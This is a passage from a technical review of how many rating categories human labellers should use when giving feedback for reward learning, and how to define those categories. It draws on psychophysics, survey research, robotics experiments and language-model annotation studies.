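A segment is rated higher when the other segments in its session are worse, so the same segment can be "good" in one session and "bad" in another. In the last row, adding one terrible segment to the good session moves the original segment up a class.

This is a plausible mechanism for drift during training. Early segments resemble the first row and late ones the second, so an agent could improve a great deal while its average rating stays much the same. Two labellers who watch the same segments will tend to drift together, so their agreement may look excellent throughout. The reward model would still receive contradictory labels, with the same behaviour rated "good" in the first hour and "bad" in the third.

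Context effects of this kind can occur on a scale of any length, so reducing ten classes to five would not solve the problem.

### From tones to behaviour

A video of a robot varies in many ways, unlike the tones in these experiments, which varied in only one. Miller limited his conclusion to single quantities because people can recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words. He found that people convey more information when they judge additional attributes, but less than the sum of the limits for each attribute. Listeners who judged both pitch and loudness conveyed 3.1 bits, although the separate limits add up to 4.8.

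The most elaborate experiment Miller describes used tones that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness, duration and location. Each attribute had five possible values, giving 15,625 different tones, and listeners rated all six attributes of each tone. Their ratings conveyed 7.2 bits in total, enough to distinguish about 150 kinds of tone without error. That averages 1.2 bits per attribute, about half of what people manage for pitch alone. Miller's explanation is that people can make rough judgments of several things at once, but each judgment is less accurate.

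We can't conclude that labellers could use 150 categories of quality, because those listeners gave six answers per tone and a labeller normally gives one per segment. The labeller has to combine speed, balance, smoothness and whatever else matters into that one answer. The extra attributes make segments easier to recognise, but they may make quality harder to judge, because the labeller has to decide how much a stumble counts against a fast run. If they weigh this differently on a second viewing, the rating will change even though they saw the same things.

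Extra attributes should help labellers when the attributes vary together. Miller cites an experiment by Eriksen in which the size, brightness and hue of squares changed together, so that the largest square always had the same brightness and hue. People conveyed 4.1 bits, compared with an average of about 2.7 when only one attribute varied. Some robot tasks may be like this, at least over part of the range. A robot that runs well is usually faster, steadier and more upright than one that runs badly, and a labeller can use any of these signs.

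Defining categories by visible events might help in a similar way. A labeller who sorts Hopper segments by how often the robot hopped can recognise what happened and relies less on a remembered level of quality. This fits White and colleagues' idea that classes need a "physical meaning", and it suggests that the limit for tones need not apply to a well-described scale. This is an argument by analogy, however, and none of these experiments compared well-described categories with vague ones.

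Miller also lists three ways around the limit: comparing items instead of judging each one alone, letting items differ in more ways, and making several simple judgments in a row. The third could mean replacing one long scale with a few short questions, such as whether the robot fell and whether it moved forward. Someone would then have to decide how to combine the answers into a reward.

### How errors grow with the number of classes

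A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how consistency can fall while ratings become more useful. Suppose the quality of segments is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a labeller's judgment of each segment has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s* = 0.05. The *n* classes have equal widths, and each rating counts as the midpoint of its class. With five classes, for example, "ok" covers 0.4 to 0.6 and counts as 0.5.

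A rating is wrong when a boundary lies between the segment's true quality and the quality the labeller judges it to have. The gap between the two averages about 0.8 × *s*, which here is 0.04. Because quality varies evenly, each boundary has about a 4% chance of falling in that gap. There are *n* − 1 boundaries, so ratings are off by an average of about

0.8 × *s* × (*n* − 1)

classes. This gives 0.16 for five classes and 0.36 for ten. The labeller is no more careless with ten classes than with five, but there are more boundaries to cross.

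The error in the recovered quality behaves differently. Its mean square is about

1/(12*n*²) + *s*²(1 − 1/*n*)

The first term is the error that would remain even if the labeller made no mistakes, because every segment in a class gets the same midpoint. It shrinks quickly as the classes get narrower. The second term comes from the labeller's errors. It is slightly smaller than *s*² because some errors at the ends of the scale have no effect. For example, a labeller who overestimates an excellent segment still puts it in the top class.

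The table below also shows how often the labeller would give a segment the same rating twice, if the errors on the two occasions are independent, and how many bits of information a rating conveys about quality.

| Classes | Average number of classes off | Same rating both times | Root mean squared error in quality | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 94% | 0.149 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 77% | 0.073 | 1.8 |
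| 10 | 0.36 | 53% | 0.056 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 30% | 0.051 | 2.3 |

With ten classes, the labeller rates nearly half of the repeated segments inconsistently. The ratings still recover quality better than those on the five-class scale, because nearly all the inconsistencies are between neighbouring classes and those classes are narrow. Exact agreement is therefore a poor way to choose between scales with different numbers of classes.

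The labeller in this example could convey at most about 2.4 bits, however many classes there were, which is between Miller's figures for loudness and pitch. A person who made no errors could convey that much with five or six classes, but this labeller conveys only 1.8 bits with five because they make mistakes near the boundaries. Adding classes beyond six can therefore still convey more information, so Miller's limit of about six and Garner's preference for more than 20 categories can both be right. The later classes add little, though. Going from ten to twenty reduces the root error only from 0.056 to 0.051.

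This assumes that *s* stays the same as the scale gets longer. If the longer scale makes each judgment noisier, the gain can disappear. For example, if the error variance *s*² doubles when the labeller moves from five classes to ten, the root error with ten classes is 0.073, the same as with five, even though the labeller's task is harder.

Adding the first few classes is much less risky than adding later ones. Going from two classes to five would still help unless the error variance grew nine or ten times, while going from ten to twenty stops helping once it grows by between a fifth and a quarter. If labellers are already very inconsistent, extra classes help little even when they cause no further noise. With *s* at 0.15, ten classes improve on five by a few per cent at most.

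If the error variance grew in proportion to the number of classes, and still equalled 0.0025 at five, seven classes would be best. (The match with Miller's seven is a coincidence, as different starting numbers would give a different answer.) Seven classes would have a root error of 0.069, hardly better than five or ten, so the exact number would matter very little near the optimum.

The evidence from simple quantities is mixed on whether a longer scale makes judgments noisier. Hake and Garner's pointer results suggest that it need not. In Stewart and colleagues' model, error measured in steps grows in proportion to the number of available answers, which is the same as a constant error on the quality scale. But they call this assumption perhaps too simple, and note that a steeper increase would better explain why people tell items apart less well in the middle of the range. A steeper increase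 would mean that additional answers add noise.

Unclear boundaries could be one cause of this in a rating task. Suppose the labeller remembers the boundaries of a five-class scale perfectly, but with ten classes the remembered position of each boundary varies between segments with a standard deviation of 0.05. That is half the width of a class, which seems plausible for the line between "fairly good" and "quite good". This variation adds to the variation in the labeller's impression, so the total variance doubles to 0.05² + 0.05² and the advantage of ten classes is gone. If better descriptions kept the ten boundaries in place, the advantage would return, even though the labeller would still contradict themselves on nearly half of the repeated segments.

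## Choosing the number of categories

Adding categories to a rating scale makes ratings less consistent but, up to a point, more informative. The best number therefore depends on how much noisier people's judgments become as categories are added, which has to be found by experiment. Very few experiments have people rate an agent's behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and surveys.

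### The test with two to eight classes

White and colleagues tested rating scales of two to eight classes on Cheetah, the simulated running robot, with three training runs for each scale. One of the authors rated the segments. The agents trained on three to seven classes did better than those trained on two or eight. White and colleagues concluded that more classes usually help, but that too many make the ratings inaccurate.

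The evidence against long scales consists of the three runs with eight classes, since seven classes still worked well. If labellers run out of meanings for the classes, it is a little odd that this happens so suddenly at the eighth. Luck could also have played a part. If scale length made no difference, two and eight classes would still be the worst two of the seven lengths tested one time in 21. That is fairly unlikely, but several other results, such as seven and eight classes doing worst, would have been just as easy to explain.

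No independent labellers took part in this test, and one person doing 21 runs may improve with practice or get tired. White and colleagues measured only the agents' performance, so the test can't show that the eight-class ratings were inconsistent, let alone that a lack of "physical meaning" caused the inconsistency.

### The same pattern without a human

A simulated labeller calculates each rating from the simulator's own reward and never makes a mistake. If agents trained on its ratings still do worse with more categories, human inconsistency can't be the reason.

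White and colleagues ran this test on two other simulated robots, collecting 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 for the four-legged Quadruped. They divided the range of rewards, up to the largest a segment could earn, into classes of equal width. More classes improved results in Walker but worsened them in Quadruped. They suggest that the positions of the class boundaries may have caused the decline.

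The longer scales probably didn't give the algorithm too little information. When classes have equal widths, the middle boundary of a four-class or six-class scale is also the boundary of the two-class scale. Merging the bottom three of six classes into one and the top three into another therefore recovers the two-class ratings exactly. So if six classes do worse than two for the same segments, the cause must be how the algorithm uses the ratings, or chance.

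The result for Quadruped also reversed in a later study, *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which again used 2,000 simulated ratings. Rose and colleagues tested two versions of the formula that predicts the ratings, with five settings of each, and six classes did better than two in all ten cases. With the original formula and the setting they recommend, the average reward was 149 for two classes and 478 for six.

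In Walker, the best number of categories depended on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The table gives the average reward over three runs.

| Learning rate | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 639 | 602 | 836 | 769 | 583 |
| 0.0003 | 468 | 505 | 703 | 626 | 791 |
| 0.0001 | 550 | 589 | 606 | 753 | 779 |
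| 0.00001 | 356 | 579 | 522 | 802 | 415 |

In the first row, intermediate numbers of classes do best and the smallest and largest numbers do badly, much as in the Cheetah test. The labeller here was a program that made no errors. Six classes gave the worst result in that row but the best at a learning rate of 0.0003.

Something similar happened in Cheetah with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that it doesn't memorise its data. Without dropout, two classes scored 584 and six scored 343. With 5% dropout, the scores were nearly equal, at 474 for two classes and 471 for six.

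These experiments are small, and Rose and colleagues call their paper a work in progress. But the results show that a test with one learning rate and one set of training options can't establish the best number of classes, even for a perfect labeller.

### Unevenly filled classes

Rose and colleagues have a different explanation for why performance sometimes falls as classes are added. People usually give ratings early in training, when the agent behaves almost at random, so some classes get many segments and others hardly any. White and colleagues had also listed this imbalance as a weakness of their method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL).

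An invented example shows how it arises. Suppose segments can earn up to 50 points, but the early ones average 5 and good ones are increasingly rare (an exponential distribution). A perfect labeller with equal-width classes would sort 1,000 segments roughly like this:

| Scale | Segments in each class, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| 2 classes | 993, 7 |
| 6 classes | 811, 153, 29, 6, 1, 0 |

The upper classes of the longer scale are nearly empty, which is a problem for RbRL because it estimates the class boundaries from the data. It sorts the segments by the return that its reward model currently predicts, then places the boundaries so that each class contains as many segments as the labeller assigned to it. If the two upper classes hold six segments and one segment, the boundary between them lies halfway between the predicted returns of two segments, so it can move whenever the model changes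 its prediction for either.

But the two-class scale is even more imbalanced. Its ratings convey about 0.06 bits each, compared with 0.86 for the six-class ratings, because the longer scale at least separates terrible segments from poor ones. Imbalance therefore doesn't obviously explain why longer scales should do worse. Rose and colleagues did not test their explanation by balancing the classes.

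Kharyal and colleagues compared RbRL with their own method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), which learns only from the order of the classes. In Reacher, the simulated arm, RbRL's results depended heavily on the number of classes, while R4's stayed much the same. In other experiments, they sampled equal numbers of segments from each class for some tasks, including Reacher. If they did so here too, class imbalance can't have caused RbRL's sensitivity to the number of classes. The comparison covers only one task and was run by the developers of the rival method, but it fits the Walker results, where changing only the training settings also changed the best number of classes.

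Poor results with a long rating scale can come from the labeller, the mix of segments or the algorithm. Researchers should repeat the training with simulated ratings before blaming the labeller. This takes no human time but requires a task with a known reward.

### How many classes people choose

Kharyal and colleagues let labellers decide for themselves. Of the eight people who took part, seven rated Reacher and six rated Hopper, the one-legged robot. After reading the instructions and practising for as long as they liked, they rated 159 clips of Reacher or 115 of Hopper. They could replay a clip, or skip it if they were unsure. The clips came from the whole course of an agent's training, so people saw both good and bad behaviour. Reacher clips lasted 50 time steps, but Hopper clips lasted up to 200 because the researchers found 50 too short to judge the hopping.

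The only limit on the scale was a minimum of two classes. The instructions gave 0 to 1 and 0 to 9 as examples. A labeller who had already given a clip the lowest rating and then saw a worse clip could add a lower class, such as −1.

People used between 4 and 12 classes. Kharyal and colleagues give averages of 6.22 for Reacher and 6.57 for Hopper, with standard deviations of about 2.3. (These can't be exactly right, because seven whole numbers cannot average 6.22 and six cannot average 6.57.)

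The averages are close to the seven points common in survey scales, but they probably overstate how many distinctions people made, because some participants used a class for only one clip. If someone sorts 100 clips into eight classes of 40, 30, 20, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the ratings carry about as much information as they would with the clips spread evenly over four classes.

Choosing six or seven classes also doesn't show that people can use that many *consistently*. A person may pick a scale of 0 to 9 because it is familiar, or because the instructions mention it, and then give the same clip a 6 one day and a 7 the next. The participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but a task can feel easy to someone who is doing it inconsistently.

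People given a free choice may also settle on fewer categories when they aren't thinking about numbers. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses*, asked 120 students to sort lists of 12 products by one attribute, such as the sweetness of drinks, into as many groups as they liked. The students made an average of 2.75 to 4.20 groups, depending on the product and the attribute.

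In a second study, 150 other students rated some of the same products on scales of three to nine points. On scales with five or more points, they spread their ratings over fewer points for attributes that the students in the first study had sorted into fewer groups. Even on the nine-point scale, they gave about nine of the twelve products one of the three ratings they used most.

Viswanathan and Sudman distinguish between the differences people can report and the differences that matter to them. A shopper who only cares whether a cereal is high or low in calories may still be able to rate cereals reliably on five points. The difference between a 4 and a 5 would be real but would not affect what the shopper buys. Similarly, a labeller may reliably rate one run slightly above another without caring which of them the robot learns.

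This is a good reason to ask labellers which differences they care about, but a weaker reason to use a short scale. A reward model can use small differences in quality even if none of them matters much to the labeller on its own, because the agent often improves in small steps.

### Survey experiments on scale length

Survey researchers have studied the length of rating scales for about a century, and many of their studies, unlike the robot studies, measured reliability directly. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Everyone answered five questions, about things such as cleanliness and prompt service, on eleven different scales in random order. Ten of the scales had 2 to 11 categories, labelled only at the ends ("very poor" and "very good"). On the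 other, people wrote any whole number from 0 to 100.

One to three weeks later, 129 of the respondents filled in the questionnaire again. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between their scores on the two occasions. Cronbach's alpha instead measures how strongly the answers to the five questions correlate with one another.

| Categories | Test–retest reliability | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
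| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Test–retest reliability was lowest with two to four categories and highest with seven to ten. Scales with two or three categories were significantly less reliable than those with six to ten. The 101-point scale was also significantly less reliable than those with eight and nine categories, but the small drop from ten categories to eleven could easily be due to chance. None of the differences in alpha was significant.

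Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten categories and suggest that the popularity of five-point scales is less justified. Their data are only weak evidence against five-point scales, whose test–retest reliability did not differ significantly from that of any other length.

Their participants also rated the scales. They found scales with five, seven and ten categories the easiest to use, and those with two to four the quickest. When asked how well each scale let them express their feelings, they gave the two-point scale 17.8 out of 100 and the 101-point scale 79.3, the highest score. But the 101-point scale was less reliable than several shorter ones, which is another reason not to treat people's preference for a scale as evidence that they use it consistently.

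These results may not carry over to rating an agent. Each person rated only one shop or restaurant, so the correlation reflects differences between people. Someone who habitually circles high numbers will do so both times, which raises the correlation even if they can't tell good service from bad. In reward learning, one labeller has to tell hundreds of segments apart. Correlation is also unaffected by any shift that applies equally to everybody, so the reliability would have been the same if all the participants had become one point stricter by the second occasion. People rating a familiar restaurant also have a stable opinion of it already, whereas a labeller forms an opinion of a clip in a few seconds.

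The earlier studies that Preston and Colman review differ on whether the number of categories matters. One study compared scales of 2 to 19 categories and found no difference in reliability or validity. In the 1950s, Bendig found that raters agreed about equally with 3, 5, 7 and 9 categories, but less with 11.

Simulations give more regular results. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, simulated the answers of 50 to 500 people to a 30-question survey, with two to nine categories per question. Reliability and validity improved as they added categories. They put the best number between four and seven, because fewer than four did worse and more than seven added almost nothing. A survey can average out the coarseness of each answer over thirty questions, but in reward learning a segment usually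 gets a single rating, so coarse categories may well do more harm there.

### Do extra categories do harm?

In some of these studies reliability levels off as the scale gets longer, and in others it falls. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) offer an explanation in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*. They simulated people whose true scores had a standard deviation of 1, added random error, and sorted the results into 2 to 100 evenly spaced categories. They measured how closely the ratings followed the order of the true scores.

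When the error was the same size for every scale, adding categories never made the ratings worse. They improved quickly up to about four to six categories, and the gains levelled off somewhere between five and ten.

They then made the error grow with the number of categories. In the mildest case, its standard deviation rose from 0.05 with two categories to 0.5 with twenty, and seven categories worked best. Doubling the standard deviation at every number of categories lowered the best number to five, and quadrupling it lowered the best number to four.

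Sun and colleagues think it's realistic that error grows as the scale gets longer, but they chose the growth rates themselves rather than measuring them in people. They acknowledge that the optimal number of categories would change with different rates.

Studies of people disagree about whether finer scales produce better ratings. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues in which people reported their feelings six times a day for two weeks, some on a seven-point scale and others on a slider from 0 to 100. The slider ratings generally correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems, which suggests that the finer scale did not mostly add noise. However, a 2019 study of a personality questionnaire found that sliders did worse than six categories on several measures of validity.

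In Viswanathan and Sudman's experiment, reliability did not consistently rise or fall as the number of scale points increased from three to nine. In Preston and Colman's study, even the 101-point scale was slightly more reliable (0.90) than the scales with two, three or four categories.

Making a scale slightly too long therefore seems less risky than making it much too short. Six or seven categories is a reasonable starting point for a single overall rating. Fewer are enough if there are only a few obvious kinds of behaviour, such as falling, standing and hopping. There is little support for using more than ten unless labellers have something visible to count or measure.

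### Running a pilot

Researchers can run a pilot to replace this starting point with a number of categories suited to their task. The procedure below combines methods from several of these studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Collect about 60 segments from early, middle and late in a training run, or from a similar task if no agent exists yet. A pilot that uses only early segments will find that labellers need few classes, because nearly everything is bad.
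2. Ask a few labellers to sort the segments into groups by quality, making as many groups as they like. The typical number of groups is the first candidate.
3. Choose a second candidate with twice as many classes. If the labellers made three groups, compare three classes with six.
4. Have each labeller rate all the segments twice on both scales, in random order and on different days. Half of them should start with the longer scale.
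5. For each scale, check how well one set of ratings predicts the order of the segments in the other set. Exact agreement would unfairly favour the shorter scale.
6. If the task has a simulator with a suitable reward, train agents on error-free ratings with both scales and at least two learning rates. If the longer scale does worse here, the problem lies in the algorithm or its settings.
7. Keep the longer scale if it gives a clearly better order and the algorithm can use it. If the two are about equal, use the shorter one, which is quicker to explain and rate with.

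If the choice is unclear, starting with more categories is safer because researchers can merge them later. Splitting a category would require new ratings, since a labeller who has rated 200 segments "good" hasn't recorded which of them were "very good".

The pilot's repeated ratings show which classes to merge. Suppose labellers first put 40 segments in class 3 and 40 in class 4. If about half of each group moves to the other class in the second rating, the labellers aren't distinguishing the two classes, and merging them loses little. Sun and colleagues mention a study of chronic pain patients in which merging categories of long rating scales improved the measurements.

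Merging categories always increases exact agreement, even when it discards useful distinctions, so higher agreement alone is not a reason to merge. Merging also can't fully correct ratings collected on a scale with too many categories. If the extra categories made labellers less sure of every boundary, the boundaries that remain after merging will still be noisy.

A rarely used category may still be valuable. If labellers rate only three segments out of 500 "very good", those three may be the only examples of what the agent should learn, and merging them into "good" would hide them. Finding more segments like them would be better.

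The best set of classes may also change during training, because labellers first need to distinguish several kinds of failure and later several kinds of success. Kharyal and colleagues changed the classes during training in their simulated experiments. For one walking task, the simulated labeller used 16 classes for the first 40 ratings and 10 after that. For example, three classes covering 0–10, 10–20 and 20–30 points became one class covering 0–30. Every boundary on the later scale was also on the earlier one, so the old ratings could be converted without new labelling.

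R4 can also accept a new class when behaviour goes beyond the existing range, which could reduce drift. A labeller who has called a clumsy run "good", and later sees a much better one, can add "very good" above it without changing what "good" means. On a fixed scale, they would have to give both runs the same rating or become stricter about what counts as "good".

It is not known how well changing the classes during training works with people, because the experiments that did it used simulated ratings. They also did not test the effect of the changes separately. Real labellers might keep using the old boundaries for a while after a change, or forget which classes had merged. Anyone who tries this should store the original rating with each segment and have labellers rate some old segments again after every change. If the new ratings don't match the old ones after conversion to the new classes,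 the labellers have moved their boundaries, and the two sets shouldn't be pooled without adjustment.

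## Giving each category a meaning that labellers can check

The organiser has to tell labellers something about what belongs in each class, however many classes there are. The table shows four ways to define the second-best of four classes for Hopper, the one-legged robot.

| Type of definition | What the labeller sees |
|---|---|
| Number | 2 |
| Evaluative word | Good |
| Observable event | The robot hops forward once |
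| Event with an anchor example | The robot hops forward once, as in this clip |

An anchor example is a sample item that serves as the standard for a class.

White and colleagues suggest only evaluative class names, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" for three classes, or "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good" for four. These names don't describe behaviour, and the range of quality each one covers depends on the number of classes. If the classes divide quality from 0 to 100 equally, a segment at 55 is "good" with two classes, "neutral" with three, "good" with four and "ok" with five. "Bad" is the second-worst of their five classes, but it is the worst on the standard scale for testing video quality, which runs from "bad" through "poor", "fair" and "good" to "excellent".

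Because their user study had only two classes, the sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour came close to being anchor examples.

Kharyal and colleagues told participants which behaviours were better than others, but let each person decide what number to give each behaviour. Two people could follow this guidance perfectly, yet one could rate a single hop 2 and the other could rate it 6.

### Replacing a remembered boundary with a test

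Labellers can separate "never hops" from "hops once" just by looking for a hop, but to separate "ok" from "good" they have to remember how good a segment must be to count as "good".

This should help labellers agree. If two labellers both look for a hop, they can give most segments the same rating even if one is much stricter about what counts as "good".

Labellers' use of a category should also drift less if it is defined by a visible event. After an hour of watching competent robots, a labeller may no longer think that a single hop looks "good", but they can still see that it is a single hop. Stewart and colleagues concluded that most error in judging tones arises when people turn an impression into an answer. If that is also true of labelling robots, class descriptions address the step where most of the error occurs.

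However, descriptions don't help a labeller who fails to see what happened. They also require the labeller to decide whether the described event occurred, which can be hard when, for example, a robot's foot only just leaves the ground.

### A four-class scale for Hopper

Kharyal and colleagues' four behaviours for Hopper (falling immediately, standing briefly, hopping once and hopping repeatedly) look like a finished scale, but a labeller would soon meet clips that they don't cover. The robot might hop three times and then fall, or stand still for the whole clip. "Immediately" and "briefly" also need a limit. One way to fill these gaps is as follows, with a limit of one second chosen for illustration:

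| Class | What the labeller has to see |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot falls within one second, without hopping |
| 1 | It stays up for at least one second but never hops |
| 2 | It hops once, or hops more often and then falls |
| 3 | It hops at least twice and does not fall |

A hop means the foot leaves the ground and lands further forward while the robot stays upright. Every clip now belongs in exactly one class, but some rankings are still debatable. A robot that stands still throughout goes in class 1, below one that hops once and crashes. Someone who cares more about avoiding damage would reverse that order. The organiser has to decide, because watching the clip more carefully can't settle the question.

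A few more rules deal with borderline cases:

- Judge only what the clip shows. If it begins with the robot in mid-air, the first landing does not count as a hop.
- Hops backwards or on the spot do not count.
- If it is still unclear after one replay whether the foot left the ground, assume that it did not.
- If the behaviour seems much better or worse than its class suggests, rate it by the rules and report it.

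The rule about unclear hops makes the scale slightly stricter, but it does so for everyone. If labellers guessed instead, they would disagree about the clips where the hop is unclear.

### Extending it to ten classes

A ten-class version might look like this:

| Class | What the labeller has to see |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot falls within half a second |
| 1 | It falls between half a second and one second |
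| 2 | It stays up for longer, then falls without hopping |
| 3 | It stays up throughout without hopping |
| 4 | It hops once, then falls |
| 5 | It hops once and stays up |
| 6 | It hops two or three times, then falls |
| 7 | It hops two or three times and stays up |
| 8 | It hops at least four times, unsteadily |
| 9 | It hops at least four times, steadily |

Several of these distinctions are poor. The half-second boundary doesn't match any change in the robot's behaviour, and labellers would need a clock to apply it. "Steadily" is another evaluative word, so each labeller has to remember how steady the robot must be to qualify. It is also unclear whether three hops and a fall are really better than one hop without a fall, and the scale has no obvious place for a robot that hops five times and then falls.

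The boundary between three hops and four is equally arbitrary, but labellers can easily check it. An arbitrary boundary doesn't have to make ratings inconsistent. If the clips were long enough, an organiser could define ten classes by the number of hops, from zero to nine, and each class would have a clear physical meaning. The number of classes that can have clear meanings therefore depends on the task and on whether good behaviour includes something labellers can count.

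But someone who can define quality by counting hops can probably write a program to count them, which leaves little need for human ratings. A reward learned from such ratings would also have the usual weakness of a hand-written one, since the agent might learn to make lots of tiny hops. Detailed definitions are most useful for things that people can recognise but programmers can't easily describe in code, such as whether an answer leaves out key information.

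### What happened when employers tried this

Psychologists have tested detailed category definitions mostly on people who rate employees. In 1963, Smith and Kendall proposed rating scales with examples of behaviour at particular points. On a scale for how a shop assistant handles complaints, an example near the top might be "offers a replacement before the customer asks". Psychologists call these behavioural expectation scales or behaviourally anchored rating scales.

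Reviewers found the results disappointing, and in 1980 Landy and Farr proposed a moratorium on such research. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues argue in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology* (2012) that researchers had used a poor measure of success. Most of the older studies looked for leniency (ratings that are too high overall) and halo (a rater's failure to distinguish between an employee's different qualities). But a good employee may deserve high ratings for everything. Later research found that these supposed errors are only weakly related to accuracy, and that ratings with more of them are sometimes more accurate.

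To measure accuracy directly, researchers usually have experts rate a video or written description of someone at work, then check how close other people's ratings come to the experts'. Few studies of scale design did this, though Hoffman and colleagues cite some with favourable results. The evidence is better for training raters with definitions and examples of effective and ineffective work, which improved accuracy in numerous studies. This suggests that the information in an anchored scale can help, although trained raters may also benefit from the practice.

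Hoffman and colleagues put the definitions and examples on the rating form itself. In their laboratory experiment, people using this form were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as people who had received training. They also compared ratings of 131 managers on an older form with ratings of 190 other managers on the new one. The new ratings distinguished better between qualities such as problem solving and stress tolerance, and contained less error. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups came from different years and the form had changed in other ways.

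Their form gives examples of effective and ineffective behaviour without tying each one to a particular point on the scale. This avoids a known problem in which raters look for the exact behaviour described in an anchor instead of treating it as one example of many. A labeller might refuse to put a clip in "hops once" because the hop is lower than the one in the anchor clip. Showing several different clips for each class should make this less likely.

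An example can also distort a rating when it matches the behaviour too well. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales with examples of good or bad teaching. The examples described things that happened in the lectures but were not typical of them. Ratings moved towards the examples, and it made no significant difference whether people read the scale before or after watching. The researchers concluded that the examples probably affected what people remembered rather than what they noticed. Memory should matter less when labellers can replay a clip of a few seconds. Still, a labeller who recognises a stumble from the "bad" anchor clip may give it too much weight in an otherwise good run.

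Scales may also work badly outside the setting they were written for. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compared a borrowed scale of Smith and Kendall's type with a simpler numerical one. Raters using the borrowed scale agreed slightly more and felt more confident, but they distinguished less well between the people they rated. The researchers suggested that some of the examples didn't suit the new setting, or that the scale worked less well because the raters hadn't helped to write it. The Hopper scale could have the same problems if someone used it for a two-legged robot.

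These studies were done in settings that differ from reward learning. According to *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems*, many of the comparisons between anchored and other scales used students rating their teachers, and both students and managers usually know the person they are rating. The studies still show that definitions can improve accuracy, but that examples must be chosen carefully.

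Clear category meanings seem neither necessary nor sufficient for consistent ratings. Preston and Colman's participants could repeat their ratings on a ten-category scale without a description of what a 6 or a 7 meant. Zhao and colleagues' experts had reference paintings but still differed widely in how generously they rated. Neither study varied the definitions, so we can't tell how much difference better or worse ones would have made.

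### Reaching a rating through questions

Test pilots use a ten-class scale, the Cooper–Harper scale, to rate how an aircraft handles. The best rating is 1 and the worst is 10. Pilots don't have to choose among all ten classes at once, because they begin with up to three yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is between 7 and 9.
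3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is between 4 and 6. If it is, the rating is between 1 and 3.

The pilot then chooses one of three descriptions. The pilot can check "adequate performance" because the people planning the test set a target in advance, such as staying within a certain distance of a given height. The choice among the three descriptions is less clear, because in the middle group it depends partly on whether the pilot had to compensate for the aircraft's faults to a "moderate", "considerable" or "extensive" degree. So the questions produce four groups with fairly clear boundaries, but the finer distinctions rely on words of degree, as "steadily" did for Hopper.

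Miller recommended replacing one difficult judgment with several simple ones, and giving each category a meaning that labellers can check is a practical way to do this. On the four-class Hopper scale, labellers answer two questions per clip. They first say whether the robot hopped. If it hopped, they say whether it hopped again and avoided falling. If it didn't hop, they say whether it stayed up for a second.

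Saving the answers as well as the final class is useful because the organiser may be able to recalculate the ratings from them if they later decide to rank the behaviours differently. The answers also show where labellers disagree. If two people give a clip a 1 and a 2, they must have disagreed about whether the robot hopped, so the definition of a hop may need work.

A long scale that labellers reach by answering questions may be worse than one with fewer classes. A mistake on an early question can move a rating by several classes, and answering questions takes time. The pilot study should test whether the questions make ratings more accurate than a plain ten-point scale would.

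### Written descriptions for language-model answers

Rating scales with detailed written descriptions are easier to find in language-model training than in robotics. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines explain every level of each scale.

Some of these descriptions are much easier to check than others. On the helpfulness scale, a 4 is "extremely helpful", a 3 is "mostly helpful" and a 2 is "partially helpful", with a sentence or so of explanation, but the wording is still mainly evaluative. On the complexity scale, annotators judge what education someone would need to write or understand the answer. The correctness scale has one quite definite boundary, since an answer can get a 3 despite a small omission but not if it contains any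 misleading or invented information.

The guidelines also cover mixed cases, such as a very long list of short items, which usually counts as verbose. Two answers of the same length can get different verbosity ratings, because a sentence of explanation may be too much for a yes-or-no question but too little for other questions.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means complete agreement.

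| Ratings | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer guidance on difficult cases, such as whether to consider earlier parts of the conversation when rating coherence. But better definitions weren't the only reason for the increase. The researchers used up to five annotators per answer and kept only the three who agreed most. If five people rate an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, this leaves 3, 3 and 4, which looks like good agreement. The company that supplied the annotators also removed the ratings of people who consistently disagreed with others. Together, these steps removed about half of all the ratings.

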